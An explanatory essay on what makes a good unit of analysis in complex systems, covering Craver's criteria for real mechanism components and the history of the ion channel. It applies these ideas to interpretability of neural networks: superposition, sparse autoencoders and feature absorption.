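# Criteria for a good unit of analysis in a complex system: stability, robust detectability and intervenability

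## What is a unit of analysis, and why is choosing one hard?

A unit of analysis is a part of a system that an investigator treats as one thing when explaining what the system does. Physiologists explain digestion with organs and enzymes, and economists explain prices with households and firms. Investigators usually choose their units early and with little argument, but the choice matters because an account that uses the wrong parts can be entirely true and still not explain how the system works. Biologists and philosophers have worried about this for decades, and the problem has returned with artificial neural networks. Their makers train them instead of assembling them from parts with known functions, so investigators have no list of parts to start from.

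### Mechanisms and their parts

Much of the vocabulary comes from the "new mechanists", a group of philosophers of science who set out in the 1990s to describe how biologists explain things. They start from a phenomenon, which is a behaviour or capacity of a system that needs explaining, such as a cell's making of protein or a rat's memory for a maze. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition, now widely used in the field, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they bring about the phenomenon.

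Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a heap. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares a sand pile with a mantle clock. The pile's mass is the sum of the masses of its grains and stays the same when they are rearranged, but a clock stops keeping time if its parts are rearranged.

"Part" is a neutral word for anything a system can be divided into, sensibly or not. In *Parts and wholes* (2015), Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, gives the example of his dog Spike, who can be divided into a front, a rear and two equal slices of middle. That division is logically permissible, but a biologist would divide Spike at the boundaries across which one organ or tissue acts on another.

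A component is a part that belongs in a good explanation of the phenomenon. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, define it as a part whose activities contribute to what the whole mechanism does. A piece, such as one of Spike's middle slices, is a part that comes from an arbitrary cut, and there is no reason to count it as a component.

A part that is not a piece can still fail to be a component. In an example from *The requirements of mechanistic explanation*, the engine and the gas tank are components of the mechanism by which a car accelerates, while the mud-flaps and the windscreen wipers are only parts of the car. A mud-flap is a perfectly good object, but it has nothing to do with acceleration. A slice of Spike, by contrast, contains organs that a dog needs to run, but citing the slice is still a poor way to explain running.

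Whether something is a component therefore depends on the phenomenon being explained. Stuart Glennan, whose *Rethinking Mechanistic Explanation* (2002) treats mechanisms as complex systems, illustrated this with the heart, which both pumps blood and makes a noise. Someone explaining the pumping will divide the heart into chambers that fill and empty, muscle that contracts, and valves that let blood through in one direction. Someone explaining the noise also needs the valves, but as flaps that snap shut and set the blood and surrounding tissue vibrating, and needs to know how stiff that tissue is and how well it carries sound. We can't list the heart's components until we have said which behaviour we want to explain. The general principle that every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon is sometimes called Glennan's law, though the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman had stated it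 in 1971.

The valves exist whether or not a physiologist is interested in them. In *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, Kaiser distinguishes the parts of a biological object, which we identify by looking at everything the object characteristically does, from the components of a mechanism, which we identify by looking at a single behaviour.

Fixing the phenomenon to be explained narrows the choice of parts but doesn't settle it. Franklin-Hall's *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* shows how easy it is to write several accurate models of one phenomenon, a neuron's release of transmitter chemicals at one end after receiving them at the other. Textbook models describe membranes, channels and ions. Another model could describe every atom, and a third could divide the cell crosswise into four chunks and describe accurately how the state of each changes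 the next. All these models have organised parts and real causal relations, but only the textbook one looks like an explanation. The carving problem is to say what distinguishes components from mere pieces, given that both appear in true causal descriptions.

Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, gave a general reason to hope that systems divide into natural parts. In 1969 he told a story about two watchmakers whom callers keep interrupting. One builds each watch in a single go and loses all her work on it at each interruption. The other first builds small stable assemblies and then puts those together, so she loses only the assembly she is working on, and she prospers. Simon concluded that systems that survive disturbance tend to be *nearly decomposable*, meaning that their elements form clusters, with strong interactions inside each cluster and weak ones between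 clusters. These clusters are the system's natural parts. But Povich and Craver point out that a regular network of simple nodes may have no such clusters, and nothing in between the single node and the behaviour of the whole.

### The visible parts of a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation whose details come from training. Its smallest working element is the neuron, which only loosely resembles the biological cell. A neuron multiplies each number in a list by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain attention heads. For each word or word fragment in a text, a head assigns weights to other positions and brings in information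 from them in proportion to those weights. Training adjusts all the network's weights, billions of them in a large model, until the outputs are good, and nobody decides what a given neuron is for.

For a given input, the numbers at one place in the network form a vector called an activation. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the activation is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a direction is a line in that space. Each neuron has its own direction, the axis along which only that neuron's number changes, but infinitely many other directions combine many neurons. A network may encode a quantity, such as how angry a text is, by how far the activation extends along one of these combined directions.

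Explaining a neural network's behavior requires dividing the network into parts, even though anyone with the weights can read every number in it. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one could in principle write out a whole language model as one gigantic composite function, but that this would be useless for explaining why the model behaves as it does in a particular context.

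Engineers divide a neural network into neurons, attention heads and layers, but these clearly separated parts often don't have clear functions. Early researchers tried using them as units of analysis, encouraged by the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which holds that the single cell is the unit of structure and function. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that single neurons turned out to be *polysemantic*, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of thing. Researchers have found polysemantic neurons in brains too. Attention heads are also polysemantic, layers are too coarse, and some of what a network encodes seems to be spread over several layers.

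### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. A feature here is an internal element of a network that researchers think encodes some property of the input. According to the hypothesis, a network can hold more features than it has neurons because each feature has its own direction, rather than its own neuron, and the directions can overlap slightly. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to each other, but vastly more at nearly right angles. Two directions picked at random in that space will typically be within a degree or two of a right angle. The overlap causes some interference, which stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

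Suppose, as a toy case, that the activation at some point in a network has two entries, and that the network has to track whether a text is in French, whether it contains computer code and whether it is about football. It can use three directions of length one, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for code and (−0.5, −0.87) for football. Two dimensions are too few for all three directions to be nearly at right angles to one another. A text that is strongly French and has neither of the other properties gives the activation (2, 0), and one that contains only code gives (−1, 1.73). The first entry changes with all three properties, so anyone who looks at that entry alone will call it polysemantic.

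If features are slanting directions, the task is to find them without knowing in advance what they are. Older techniques such as principal component analysis can return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so under superposition they are bound to miss some. The sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first, does not have that limit. Given an activation $x$, it computes

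$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b), \qquad x' = W_{dec}\,z + c.$$

The vector $z$ holds the latents, usually many more of them than $x$ has entries. The matrix $W_{enc}$ and the offsets $b$ determine how strongly each latent comes on. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, and $x'$ is the attempt to rebuild $x$ by adding up those directions, each in the amount given by its latent, plus a constant $c$. Training looks for values that make the following loss small, on average, over a large number of activations:

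$$L = \lVert x - x' \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilding. The second is a sparsity penalty, which favours using few latents at a time, and the researcher sets its weight $\lambda$. (The columns of $W_{dec}$ have to keep a fixed length. Otherwise training could make the penalty vanish by shrinking the latents and stretching the columns.)

Suppose both matrices contain the three toy directions, and $b$ and $c$ are zero. For the French text, multiplying (2, 0) by each direction gives 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into latents of 2, 0 and 0, so the rebuilt activation is twice the French direction, which is (2, 0) again. The error is zero and, with $\lambda$ at 0.1, the loss is 0.2. A text with both French and code at strength 2 has the activation (1, 1.73). Its latents are 1, 1 and 0, half of what they should be, so the rebuilt activation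 is half as long as the original and the loss rises to 1.2.

An alternative set of latents is based on the two axes instead of the three properties, with one latent for each direction along each axis. These four latents reconstruct every activation perfectly.

| Text | Activation | Loss with three slanting latents | Loss with four axis latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| French only | (2, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
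| Code only | (−1, 1.73) | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| French and code | (1, 1.73) | 1.20 | 0.27 |

The axes never do worse than the slanting directions on the error term alone. The slanting directions score better overall only because of the penalty, and only when mixed texts are rare. With these hand-set weights, the axes score better once more than about one text in twenty has two of the properties. The directions that the network "really" uses don't change, but the directions the method selects depend on the penalty and the mix of texts. Sharkey and colleagues report that in full-sized models, too, the latents change with the data used to train the autoencoder.

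Another reason for caution is that latents don't capture everything in a network's activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside OpenAI's GPT-4 with versions rebuilt from 16 million latents. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The method also assumes that concepts correspond to directions, which is true of many concepts but, in some models, not all. And two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network may learn different latents. Researchers therefore tend to use "latent" for what the autoencoder learned, and leave open whether it corresponds to a feature of the network.

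To find out what a part does, as opposed to when it is active, researchers interfere with it. *Ablation* removes a part's activity, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value. *Patching* replaces a part's activity on one input with its activity on another. *Steering* adds to the activation along a chosen direction. The result depends on how the researchers divided the network into parts. In the toy network, setting the first entry to zero removes French and weakens code from 2 to 1.5, which would be odd if the first entry were a unit. Researchers use the same interventions on larger parts, including circuits, which are sets of elements and connections that carry out a task together.

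### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is also ambiguous. Researchers use it both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for something in the input, such as a curve in an image or the positive tone of a review. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) separate the two with a distinction from philosophy of mind. They call the internal thing the *vehicle* of a representation and the property it stands for the *content*.

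What a network has learned to represent, such as facts about a language model's user, is a separate question from which vehicles carry those contents. The vehicles might be single neurons, directions that combine several neurons, or something more complicated. Two people can agree that a model encodes the Golden Gate Bridge and still disagree about where in the model it does so. Researchers can ablate or steer only the vehicle, not the thing it represents.

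Choosing a unit means first choosing a vehicle, and a convincing label doesn't settle which one to choose. In the toy case, "contains code" is an excellent description of one slanting direction. It is also a fair description of the second entry of the activation, which is high for code, low for football and zero for French. Both descriptions rest on true observations, and an experimenter could change the network's behaviour through either. A large model has far more candidates, including neurons, heads, layers, directions, circuits, and a new set of latents from every autoencoder trained on it. Since brains and networks can each be divided in so many ways, we need a reason to call any particular part a real unit. Craver's proposal for brains was, roughly, that real parts are stable, can be detected by more than one method, and can be used to change other things.

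## Where do the criteria come from?

Craver set out his criteria in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) and again in his book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). The 2006 version has five criteria, and he credits the first three to other philosophers.

| Criterion | What Craver asks of a real part | Whom he credits |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | It has a cluster of properties that stay together | Richard Boyd, for his work on natural kinds |
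| Robust detectability | Investigators can detect it with several devices that have different causes at work in them and rest on different theories | William Wimsatt |
| Intervenability | Investigators can use it to change other parts, properties or activities | Ian Hacking |
| Plausibility | It exists under the conditions relevant to the explanation, and not only in a contrived experiment or a diseased organism | – |
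| Relevance | It makes a difference to the phenomenon | – |

Franklin-Hall, working from the book, lists the first four criteria and leaves out relevance. She also quotes a second phrasing of stability, that components should be "loci of stable generalizations", which means roughly that what we learn about a component should stay true of it.

### Models that reproduce and models that explain

Craver wrote the list because a model can predict a system's behaviour without explaining it. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles, for example, predicts where the planets will appear in the night sky, but nobody now thinks it explains why they move. Craver calls such a model *phenomenal* because it describes the behaviour correctly without describing what produces it.

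Other models describe inner workings, though perhaps the wrong ones. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. A programmer can simulate part of human vision in LISP without supposing that the brain carries out LISP's basic operations. A model like this, when offered as a conjecture about how the real system works, is a *how-possibly* model. It describes parts and activities that would produce the phenomenon if they existed. A *how-actually* model describes the parts and activities that do produce it. Craver took the distinction from a 2000 paper he wrote with Peter Machamer and Lindley Darden. That paper also includes "how-plausibly" models, which fall in between and are consistent to some degree with what is already known about the parts.

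A how-possibly model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly, so a better fit won't turn it into a how-actually model. For that, the parts it describes must exist in the system, so Craver needed a way to tell real components from what he calls fictional posits.

Craver gives a practical reason why fictional parts are a problem even when a model's predictions are right. With a model of the real mechanism, we can predict what would happen under a wider range of changes, including changes that would break the regularity a phenomenal model summarises, and so we have more control. He cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments with chimpanzees, which learned to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick while avoiding a trap in the tube's floor. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, the chimpanzees kept avoiding it, apparently because they had learned a rule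 that worked without learning why it worked.

Craver and David Kaplan made the demand more explicit in 2011. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their version requires the variables in an explanatory model to correspond to components, activities and organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables to correspond to causal relations between components. They asked for only some of the mechanism's details. But anyone applying this requirement must already know what counts as a component, so the earlier list is still needed.

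### Hodgkin and Huxley's particles

Craver's main example is the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre. At rest, the inside of a nerve cell is about 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During an action potential the membrane lets in sodium ions, which carry positive charge and drive the voltage up to about +35 millivolts. It then lets out potassium ions, which bring the voltage back down. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured these currents in the giant nerve fibre of the squid, and in 1952 they published an equation for the total current $I$ across the membrane:

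$$I = C_M\frac{dV}{dt} + G_K\,n^4\,(V - V_K) + G_{Na}\,m^3h\,(V - V_{Na}) + G_l\,(V - V_l).$$

Here $V$ is how far the voltage has moved from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and the other three are the currents carried by potassium, sodium, and a small leak of other ions. Each of these three is a conductance multiplied by a driving force. For potassium, $G_K$ is the largest conductance the membrane can have, and $V_K$ is the value of $V$ at which there is no net flow of potassium. The variable $n$ varies between 0 and 1 with voltage and time, and $n^4$ is the fraction of $G_K$ available at a given moment. Similarly, $m$ and $h$ determine the fraction of the sodium conductance that is available.

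The fourth power comes from the shape of the measured curves. When Hodgkin and Huxley stepped the voltage up, the potassium conductance rose only after a delay, along an S-shaped curve. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* reports that when they stepped it back down, the conductance fell exponentially, and much faster than it had risen. A variable that approaches its new value exponentially has no such delay, but raising it to the fourth power produces one. Suppose that $n$ climbs from 0 towards 1 with a time constant of one millisecond. After 0.2 milliseconds $n$ is 0.18, but $n^4$ is only 0.001. After one millisecond $n$ is 0.63 and $n^4$ is 0.16. If $n$ instead falls from 1 towards 0 with the same time constant, after one millisecond $n$ is 0.37 and $n^4$ is 0.02.

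A natural physical picture behind this is that each potassium pathway has four charged particles in the membrane, which move independently when the voltage changes, and potassium can pass only when all four are in position. If $n$ is the probability that any one particle is in position, $n^4$ is the probability that all four are. The pathway opens slowly because it stays closed until the last particle is in position, and it closes quickly because only one particle has to leave. For sodium, Hodgkin and Huxley imagined three "activation" particles, which gives $m^3$, and one more that can block the current, with $h$ as the probability that it isn't blocking.

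The equation accounts for the action potential's shape, threshold and speed along the fibre, and for the period afterwards in which the fibre is hard to excite again. Hodgkin and Huxley still declined to infer that the particles existed. In *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction* (1952), they remarked that nobody knew the membrane's thickness or composition, and that their experiments were unlikely to reveal the molecular events behind the changes in permeability. They thought equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the electrical behaviour equally well. They wrote, in a passage Craver quotes, that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had tentatively considered. They had already given up one mechanism, in which carrier molecules carried the ions across the membrane, because it did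 not fit the data. Hodgkin recalled that they then settled for the "more pedestrian aim" of finding a simple set of equations.

Craver agrees with them. The equations for $n$, $m$ and $h$ are a phenomenal model, and adding the particles makes them a how-possibly model at most. He quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who noted that Hodgkin and Huxley could have used lookup tables for the conductances instead. A table of measured values would also have reproduced the action potential, with no assumptions about particles.

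Craver thinks the rest of what Hodgkin and Huxley knew partially explained the action potential. They knew that ions cross the membrane, that these movements are currents, and that changes in permeability control them. In his view, this was a sketch that included real components but didn't explain the changes in permeability.

### How the channel became a component

Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong tried to fill that gap in the 1960s. They conjectured that ions cross through water-filled pores made of protein, that sodium and potassium have separate pores, and that the pores have gates. They called the pores channels. Many of their colleagues preferred carriers, or explanations without any special pathway. In *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (2025), Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini recount how the chair of a session at the 1966 Biophysical Society meeting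 told speakers not to use the word "channel". When Hille and Armstrong protested, he let them use it as long as it implied no mechanism. Kenneth Cole, a senior figure in the field, read a draft of Hille's review and worried that Hille was pushing his channel arguments too far.

The evidence that changed people's minds accumulated over roughly a decade, and some of the earliest came from interventions. Tetraethylammonium, a small charged molecule, blocked the potassium current and left the sodium current alone. Tetrodotoxin, a poison found in certain fish, did the reverse. These results were hard to reconcile with a single pathway that let sodium through first and potassium afterwards.

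Armstrong then attached longer and longer oily tails to the tetraethylammonium molecule. When he applied a version with a nine-carbon tail from inside the fibre, the potassium current started and then died away instead of simply being suppressed, as one would expect if the pathway had to open before the molecule could get in and plug it. The block also cleared faster when there was more potassium outside. Both results fit the idea that the pathway was a pore, and Armstrong thought that only a pore could explain them. Craver gives similar examples of intervenability, in which investigators can manipulate sodium channels to change the sodium conductance, alter the membrane's voltage and open potassium channels.

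For robust detectability, the strongest evidence is a number that two quite different methods agreed on. In the mid-1970s, researchers could not record from a single sodium channel, but they estimated its conductance from fluctuations in the current through a whole patch of membrane. Many small channels and a few large ones can give the same average current, but the current through the large ones fluctuates more. If $N$ channels open and close independently, each open with probability $p$ and passing a current $i$ when open, the average current is $Npi$ and its variance is $Np(1-p)i^2$. Dividing the variance by the average gives $i(1-p)$, which is close to $i$ when $p$ is small. The researchers estimated a conductance of 7 to 9 picosiemens for the sodium channels of a vertebrate nerve fibre.

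Meanwhile Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann had found a way to press a fine glass pipette against a cell so that it isolated a few square micrometres of membrane. In 1976 they published recordings from frog muscle in which the current jumped between fixed levels as single channels opened and closed. Those channels respond to a chemical signal. Direct measurements of the sodium channel came later, and Catacuzzeno and colleagues report that the conductance was very close to the earlier estimate. The earlier estimate depends on a statistical argument about many channels, and the direct measurement depends on a good seal between glass and membrane, so the two are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount.

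Craver also lists purification, electron microscopy, X-ray crystallography, and mutations at chosen sites in the protein. Some of this evidence is less independent than it appears. The researchers who first purified the sodium channel, from the electric organs of eels, used tetrodotoxin to identify it, so their result and the earlier blocking experiments both relied on the toxin binding to the channel. They isolated a protein of about 230 kilodaltons, and a further experiment settled the matter by showing that this protein conducted sodium when inserted into artificial membranes.

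The stable cluster of properties took longest to identify. In the early 1960s, "channel" meant little more than a hole. Hille then tested which ions could get through, and estimated that the narrowest part of the sodium channel measured about 3.1 by 5.1 ångströms. Size alone did not determine which ions passed, since hydroxyguanidinium, a fairly large ion, went through and the smaller methylammonium did not. Hille explained this by proposing that ions shed some of their surrounding water and form bonds with the wall of the pore. In 1984 another group worked out the sequence of the sodium channel, a chain of more than 1,800 amino acids with four similar domains. By then a single kind of protein accounted for selectivity, sensitivity to voltage, rapid inactivation and the effect of the toxin. Craver thinks details like these made it increasingly difficult to treat channels as a mere hypothesis.

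He offers no finding about channels under plausibility, but their history illustrates why he needs the criterion. In the 1960s researchers added a protein extract to artificial membranes made of fat molecules and saw small steps of current like those they expected from a channel. Gramicidin, a short peptide, had a similar effect. These experiments showed that proteins and peptides can make pores, but not that nerve cells use such pores. To show that, someone had to find channels in cells. MacKinnon (2018), who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the structure of potassium channels, credits Neher and Sakmann's technique with revealing an extraordinary diversity of channels in living cells throughout nature.

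Craver's plausibility requirement allows artificial experiments. Hodgkin and Huxley used electrodes to hold the voltage of their squid fibres constant, a condition that never occurs naturally in squid. The requirement is that investigators should be able to show that the part exists in the circumstances they want to explain. Someone explaining a disease can therefore cite a part that healthy organisms lack, but should not cite one that only healthy organisms have.

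Finally, relevance separates channels from the many other real things in a nerve cell. DNA and the membrane around the nucleus would pass the other tests easily, but Craver doesn't count them as components of the mechanism that gives the action potential its shape. He does count sodium channels, because inactivating them with a drug changes the rising phase of the action potential, and injecting current into the cell to change its overall behaviour changes the channels' conductance. Craver calls this two-way test mutual manipulability.

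### What kind of test is it?

Craver calls the activation particles "fictional constructs" and compares them with Ptolemy's circles. Later findings make that comparison look somewhat unfair. Hodgkin and Huxley realized that charged particles moving within the membrane would produce a tiny current. They tried to record it, failed, and concluded that any such current could hardly be more than a few percent of the ionic currents. Two groups recorded it in 1973, at about 2% of the peak sodium current. It comes from four charged segments of the sodium channel protein, one in each domain, which move when the voltage changes and open the way for ions. But these segments are parts of a larger protein, and they don't correspond neatly to three activation particles and one that blocks.

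Craver knows about the resemblance, but says that the fit is imperfect and that, as far as it goes, it is luck. One can accept this about the evidence available in 1952, when the only support for the particles was that equations suggested by them fitted the curves. But then an investigator in 1952 could have applied every criterion correctly, declined to believe in the particles, and been partly wrong about the membrane. The list is therefore better understood as a guide to when we are entitled to believe in a part than as a test of whether the part exists. Craver himself describes it as a step towards saying when one is "justified in presuming" that one has got beyond a how-possibly account.

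This also helps to explain why he writes that there is "no clear evidential threshold" at which a posit becomes a real component. Biophysicists accepted the channel in stages, first as separate pathways for sodium and potassium, then as pores, then as pores made of protein. As late as 1973 Armstrong and his co-workers wrote that there was "surprisingly little evidence" for the protein. In 1978, two years after the single-channel recordings were published, a paper by Hille that treated potassium channels as pores still had trouble with reviewers. A reasonable sceptic could have been persuaded at several different points, and the list of criteria doesn't determine which was the right one.

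Craver adds that the list is not exhaustive. He designed it mainly to distinguish real parts, such as channels, from things that might not exist, rather than to solve the carving problem. Franklin-Hall doubts that the same criteria can rule out a quarter of a neuron as a part, since it certainly exists.

### Glennan's condition on parts

Among the new mechanists, Glennan put conditions on parts before Craver did. In a 1996 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that parts need "a kind of robustness and reality" that doesn't depend on their place in the mechanism. An investigator should be able, at least in principle, to remove a part and study its properties elsewhere. In 2002 he asked that parts be robust or stable, meaning that their properties stay much the same when nothing interferes with them.

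Glennan and Craver mean different things by "robust." Glennan uses it for a part that holds together and could survive a change of surroundings. Craver, following Wimsatt, uses it for evidence that comes from several independent sources. Glennan's condition is therefore closer to Craver's stability than to his robust detectability. A part could be robust in one sense but not the other. For example, four kinds of instrument might detect a molecule that lasts for a microsecond, while only one might detect a very durable object.

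The sodium channel meets even the demanding 1996 version of Glennan's requirement. Researchers removed it from the eel, and it still conducted sodium in an artificial membrane. Other legitimate parts might not keep working once removed. The Encyclopedia notes the worry that Glennan's requirement is too strong for the short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms, and for the mechanism of natural selection. Craver's list omits this requirement but calls for evidence that Glennan's condition leaves out.

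### The criteria in current use

Philosophers and neuroscientists still use these criteria in their arguments. *Theoretical strategies for an embodied cognitive neuroscience* (Mougenot and Matheson, 2024) recommends mechanistic explanation to researchers who think the mind depends on the body and its surroundings as well as the brain. Critics quote Mougenot and Matheson as saying that the parts of such a mechanism should be "robustly identifiable, stable, manipulable" and plausible, which is Craver's list almost word for word. The system they want to divide is larger than Craver's because it includes the body and the environment.

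The proposal drew several replies. *Embodied (4EA) Cognitive Computational Neuroscience* supports the search for mechanisms that span brain, body and environment. *Beyond embodiment* (2024) criticizes the proposed integration and favors studying whole animals in their environments and the evolution of nervous systems. It describes that work as compatible with a broad kind of mechanistic explanation.

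Richmond, Bowen and colleagues object more directly in *Imposing vs finding unity*. They argue that some of the research Mougenot and Matheson want to include doesn't look for parts at all. Anthony Chemero, for example, explains behaviour with equations that predict how an agent will act in its environment. One of his main examples, the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model, treats aspects of human behaviour as a system of coupled oscillators without specifying which parts of the brain are responsible. Chemero accepts this kind of model as an explanation, whereas Hodgkin and Huxley thought their 1952 equations, which are of the same kind, fell short of one.

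Their other objection is that even if we accept the criteria, brains may not have parts that meet them. Michael Anderson, a coauthor, has argued that groups of neurons come together to perform a task and then dissolve, and other researchers have argued that a component of the brain can change its function considerably over time. If so, the parts responsible for a mental capacity may be real but short-lived, at least sometimes. A sodium channel meets the stability criterion more easily, because it is the same protein doing the same job from one pulse to the next. A group of neurons might keep its properties for the two seconds that a task lasts and never form again. Whether that is stable enough depends on how long a part must last and what changes it must withstand, and Craver's list doesn't specify either.

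## What does it mean for a part to be stable?

Craver took his stability criterion from Richard Boyd, who wanted to know why some categories support prediction and others don't. For example, a doctor can predict many things she hasn't yet observed about a patient from a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis, but almost nothing from the fact that the patient was born on a Tuesday. Boyd proposed that certain properties occur together because something in the world keeps them together. He called such a category a *homeostatic property cluster*, by analogy with the processes that keep a body's temperature steady.

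### Clusters and what holds them together

De Canson's main example in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* is multiple sclerosis. Immune cells attack myelin, the sheath that insulates nerve fibres, and leave plaques that impair signalling. This one process explains why patients lose vision when plaques form on the optic nerve, why lesions appear on brain scans, why drugs that dampen the immune system often help, and why disability tends to increase. A patient need not have all of these properties, but a doctor who finds some of them has reason to expect others because they share a cause.

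The sodium channel is a cluster of the same kind, with a single protein as the common source of its properties.

De Canson points out that Boyd's original wording, in 1988, allowed for some of the properties favouring the presence of the others, an underlying mechanism maintaining them all, or both. Most philosophers now discuss a narrower version that keeps only the mechanism.

Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that we should keep the cluster and drop the mechanism, partly because a mechanism isn't enough for stability. His guest room has its own thermostat, which keeps the temperature steady as long as it has power. If the wiring is unreliable, the guests will complain, even though the thermostat is a good homeostatic mechanism. He could build a robot to switch the thermostat back on, but then he would have to ask how reliable the robot is. A guest needs to know whether the temperature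 will stay steady, and can't tell that just from knowing there is a mechanism.

Craver raised a related problem in 2009. Suppose two liver cells belong to one kind because the same kind of mechanism maintains their properties. We then have to say when two mechanisms are of the same kind. If we answer by pointing to the mechanisms behind those mechanisms, the same question arises about them, and so on without end.

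Slater also argues that a cluster of properties can be stable without a mechanism maintaining it. Two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, are so alike that biologists at first thought them physically identical. They don't interbreed, so interbreeding can't be keeping them alike. They inherited the same properties, and nothing has yet made them diverge. In another of his cases, the main force acting on a species is natural selection that favours individuals at both extremes and is slowly splitting the species. An ecologist who studies it over a few years can still rely on its usual properties.

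De Canson accepts that some kinds, such as the chemical elements, have no mechanism behind them, but she thinks diseases always do. On her account, iron-deficiency anaemia is a disease and has a mechanism, while slightly low iron without symptoms is not a disease. So requiring a mechanism may suit medicine but not every field. It suits trained networks rather badly, because the weights stay fixed once training ends and no process corrects a latent that starts to behave differently. If a latent's properties stay together, the case is closer to the fruit flies than to the thermostat.

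### Stable in what respect, and over what range?

Without the mechanism, Slater needs another way to say what makes a cluster stable. He distinguishes two forms of stability. A kind has *instance stability* if its individual members tend to keep their properties. It has *cliquish stability* if finding some of its properties is good evidence that the others are present. If five friends always go out together and you see three of them at the cinema, you can infer that the other two are probably nearby, but not how long the group will stay.

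Slater thinks that cliquish stability is the one that supports inference. He defines it in the logic of counterfactuals, but a simpler version uses probabilities. Let $C$ be the cluster, $S$ a smaller group of properties from it, and $R$ a range of conditions. The cluster is stable over $R$ if

$$P_r(\text{most of } C \mid S) \geq t \quad \text{for many choices of } S \text{ and every condition } r \text{ in } R.$$

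The threshold $t$ sets how reliable the inference must be. Slater lets each field choose its own $t$ and $R$. He borrows Marc Lange's example of the belief among anthropologists that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A. If true, this is an accident of who crossed from Siberia, and a warmer winter twelve thousand years ago might have made it false. An emergency doctor can still rely on it, because her decisions don't depend on how that migration might have gone.

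To call a part stable is therefore to say something incomplete, like calling a town "near". We have to add which properties stay together and over what range of conditions. (How wide a range Craver's criterion requires is a question that Franklin-Hall has pressed against him.)

Researchers who study neural networks use "stable" in several senses, often without saying which. If someone trains a sparse autoencoder twice and gets the same latents, the method is stable, which matters for robust detection. Other researchers test the stability of the part itself. They check whether a latent or head responds to the same thing in new contexts, whether its effects match what activates it, and whether it survives further training.

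### The cluster of a single latent

For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, by prompting it for the first letters of words. One latent in an early layer, number 6510, appeared to mean "starts with S". If that label is right, the latent should have a cluster of properties.

| Property | What the label leads us to expect | What a break would look like |
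|---|---|---|
| What activates it | Words that begin with S | It stays at zero on some of those words |
| What it promotes | The answer "S" when the prompt asks for a first letter | It is active, but removing it leaves the answer alone or affects a different letter |
| What it feeds | Attention heads that carry the letter from the word to the place where the model answers | After more training, those heads rely on some other direction |

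If the cluster is stable, an investigator who has checked one row can predict the others. Someone who has seen the latent activate for "sun" and "sister" can expect it to activate for "silver" too, and the model to name the first letter of "silver" less accurately without the latent.

### Feature absorption

The first row fails because latent 6510 does not activate on the word "short", though it is a fairly good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a detector's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it catches, and 1 is perfect.) The model can still spell "short", and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled activations) still detects the S.

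Another latent, number 1085, activates on variants of the word "short". Its direction points about a fifth as much towards "starts with S" as the main latent's does, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed latent 1085, the model's preference for the right letter fell far more than when they removed any other latent. They then removed the "starts with S" component from its direction and repeated the test, and the effect disappeared. They call this *feature absorption*, where a latent for something specific represents the general feature in place of a more general latent, which then fails to activate.

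This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for the word "short", both of length one and at right angles. Suppose the activation is $s$ for most S words and $s + w$ for "short". We want the autoencoder to have one latent for each direction. On "short", it would then set both latents to 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the second latent's direction changes to $(s+w)/\sqrt{2}$, the autoencoder can leave the first latent at zero on "short" and set the second to $\sqrt{2}$. This also reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the penalty is only $1.41\lambda$.

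An ordinary encoder can do this. If the first latent takes the dot product of the activation with $s - w$, it gives $1$ for "sun" and $1 - 1 = 0$ for "short". If the second uses $\sqrt{2}\,w$, it gives $0$ for "sun" and $\sqrt{2}$ for "short". Both solutions have zero error, so the one whose first latent doesn't fire on "short" has the lower loss however small $\lambda$ is.

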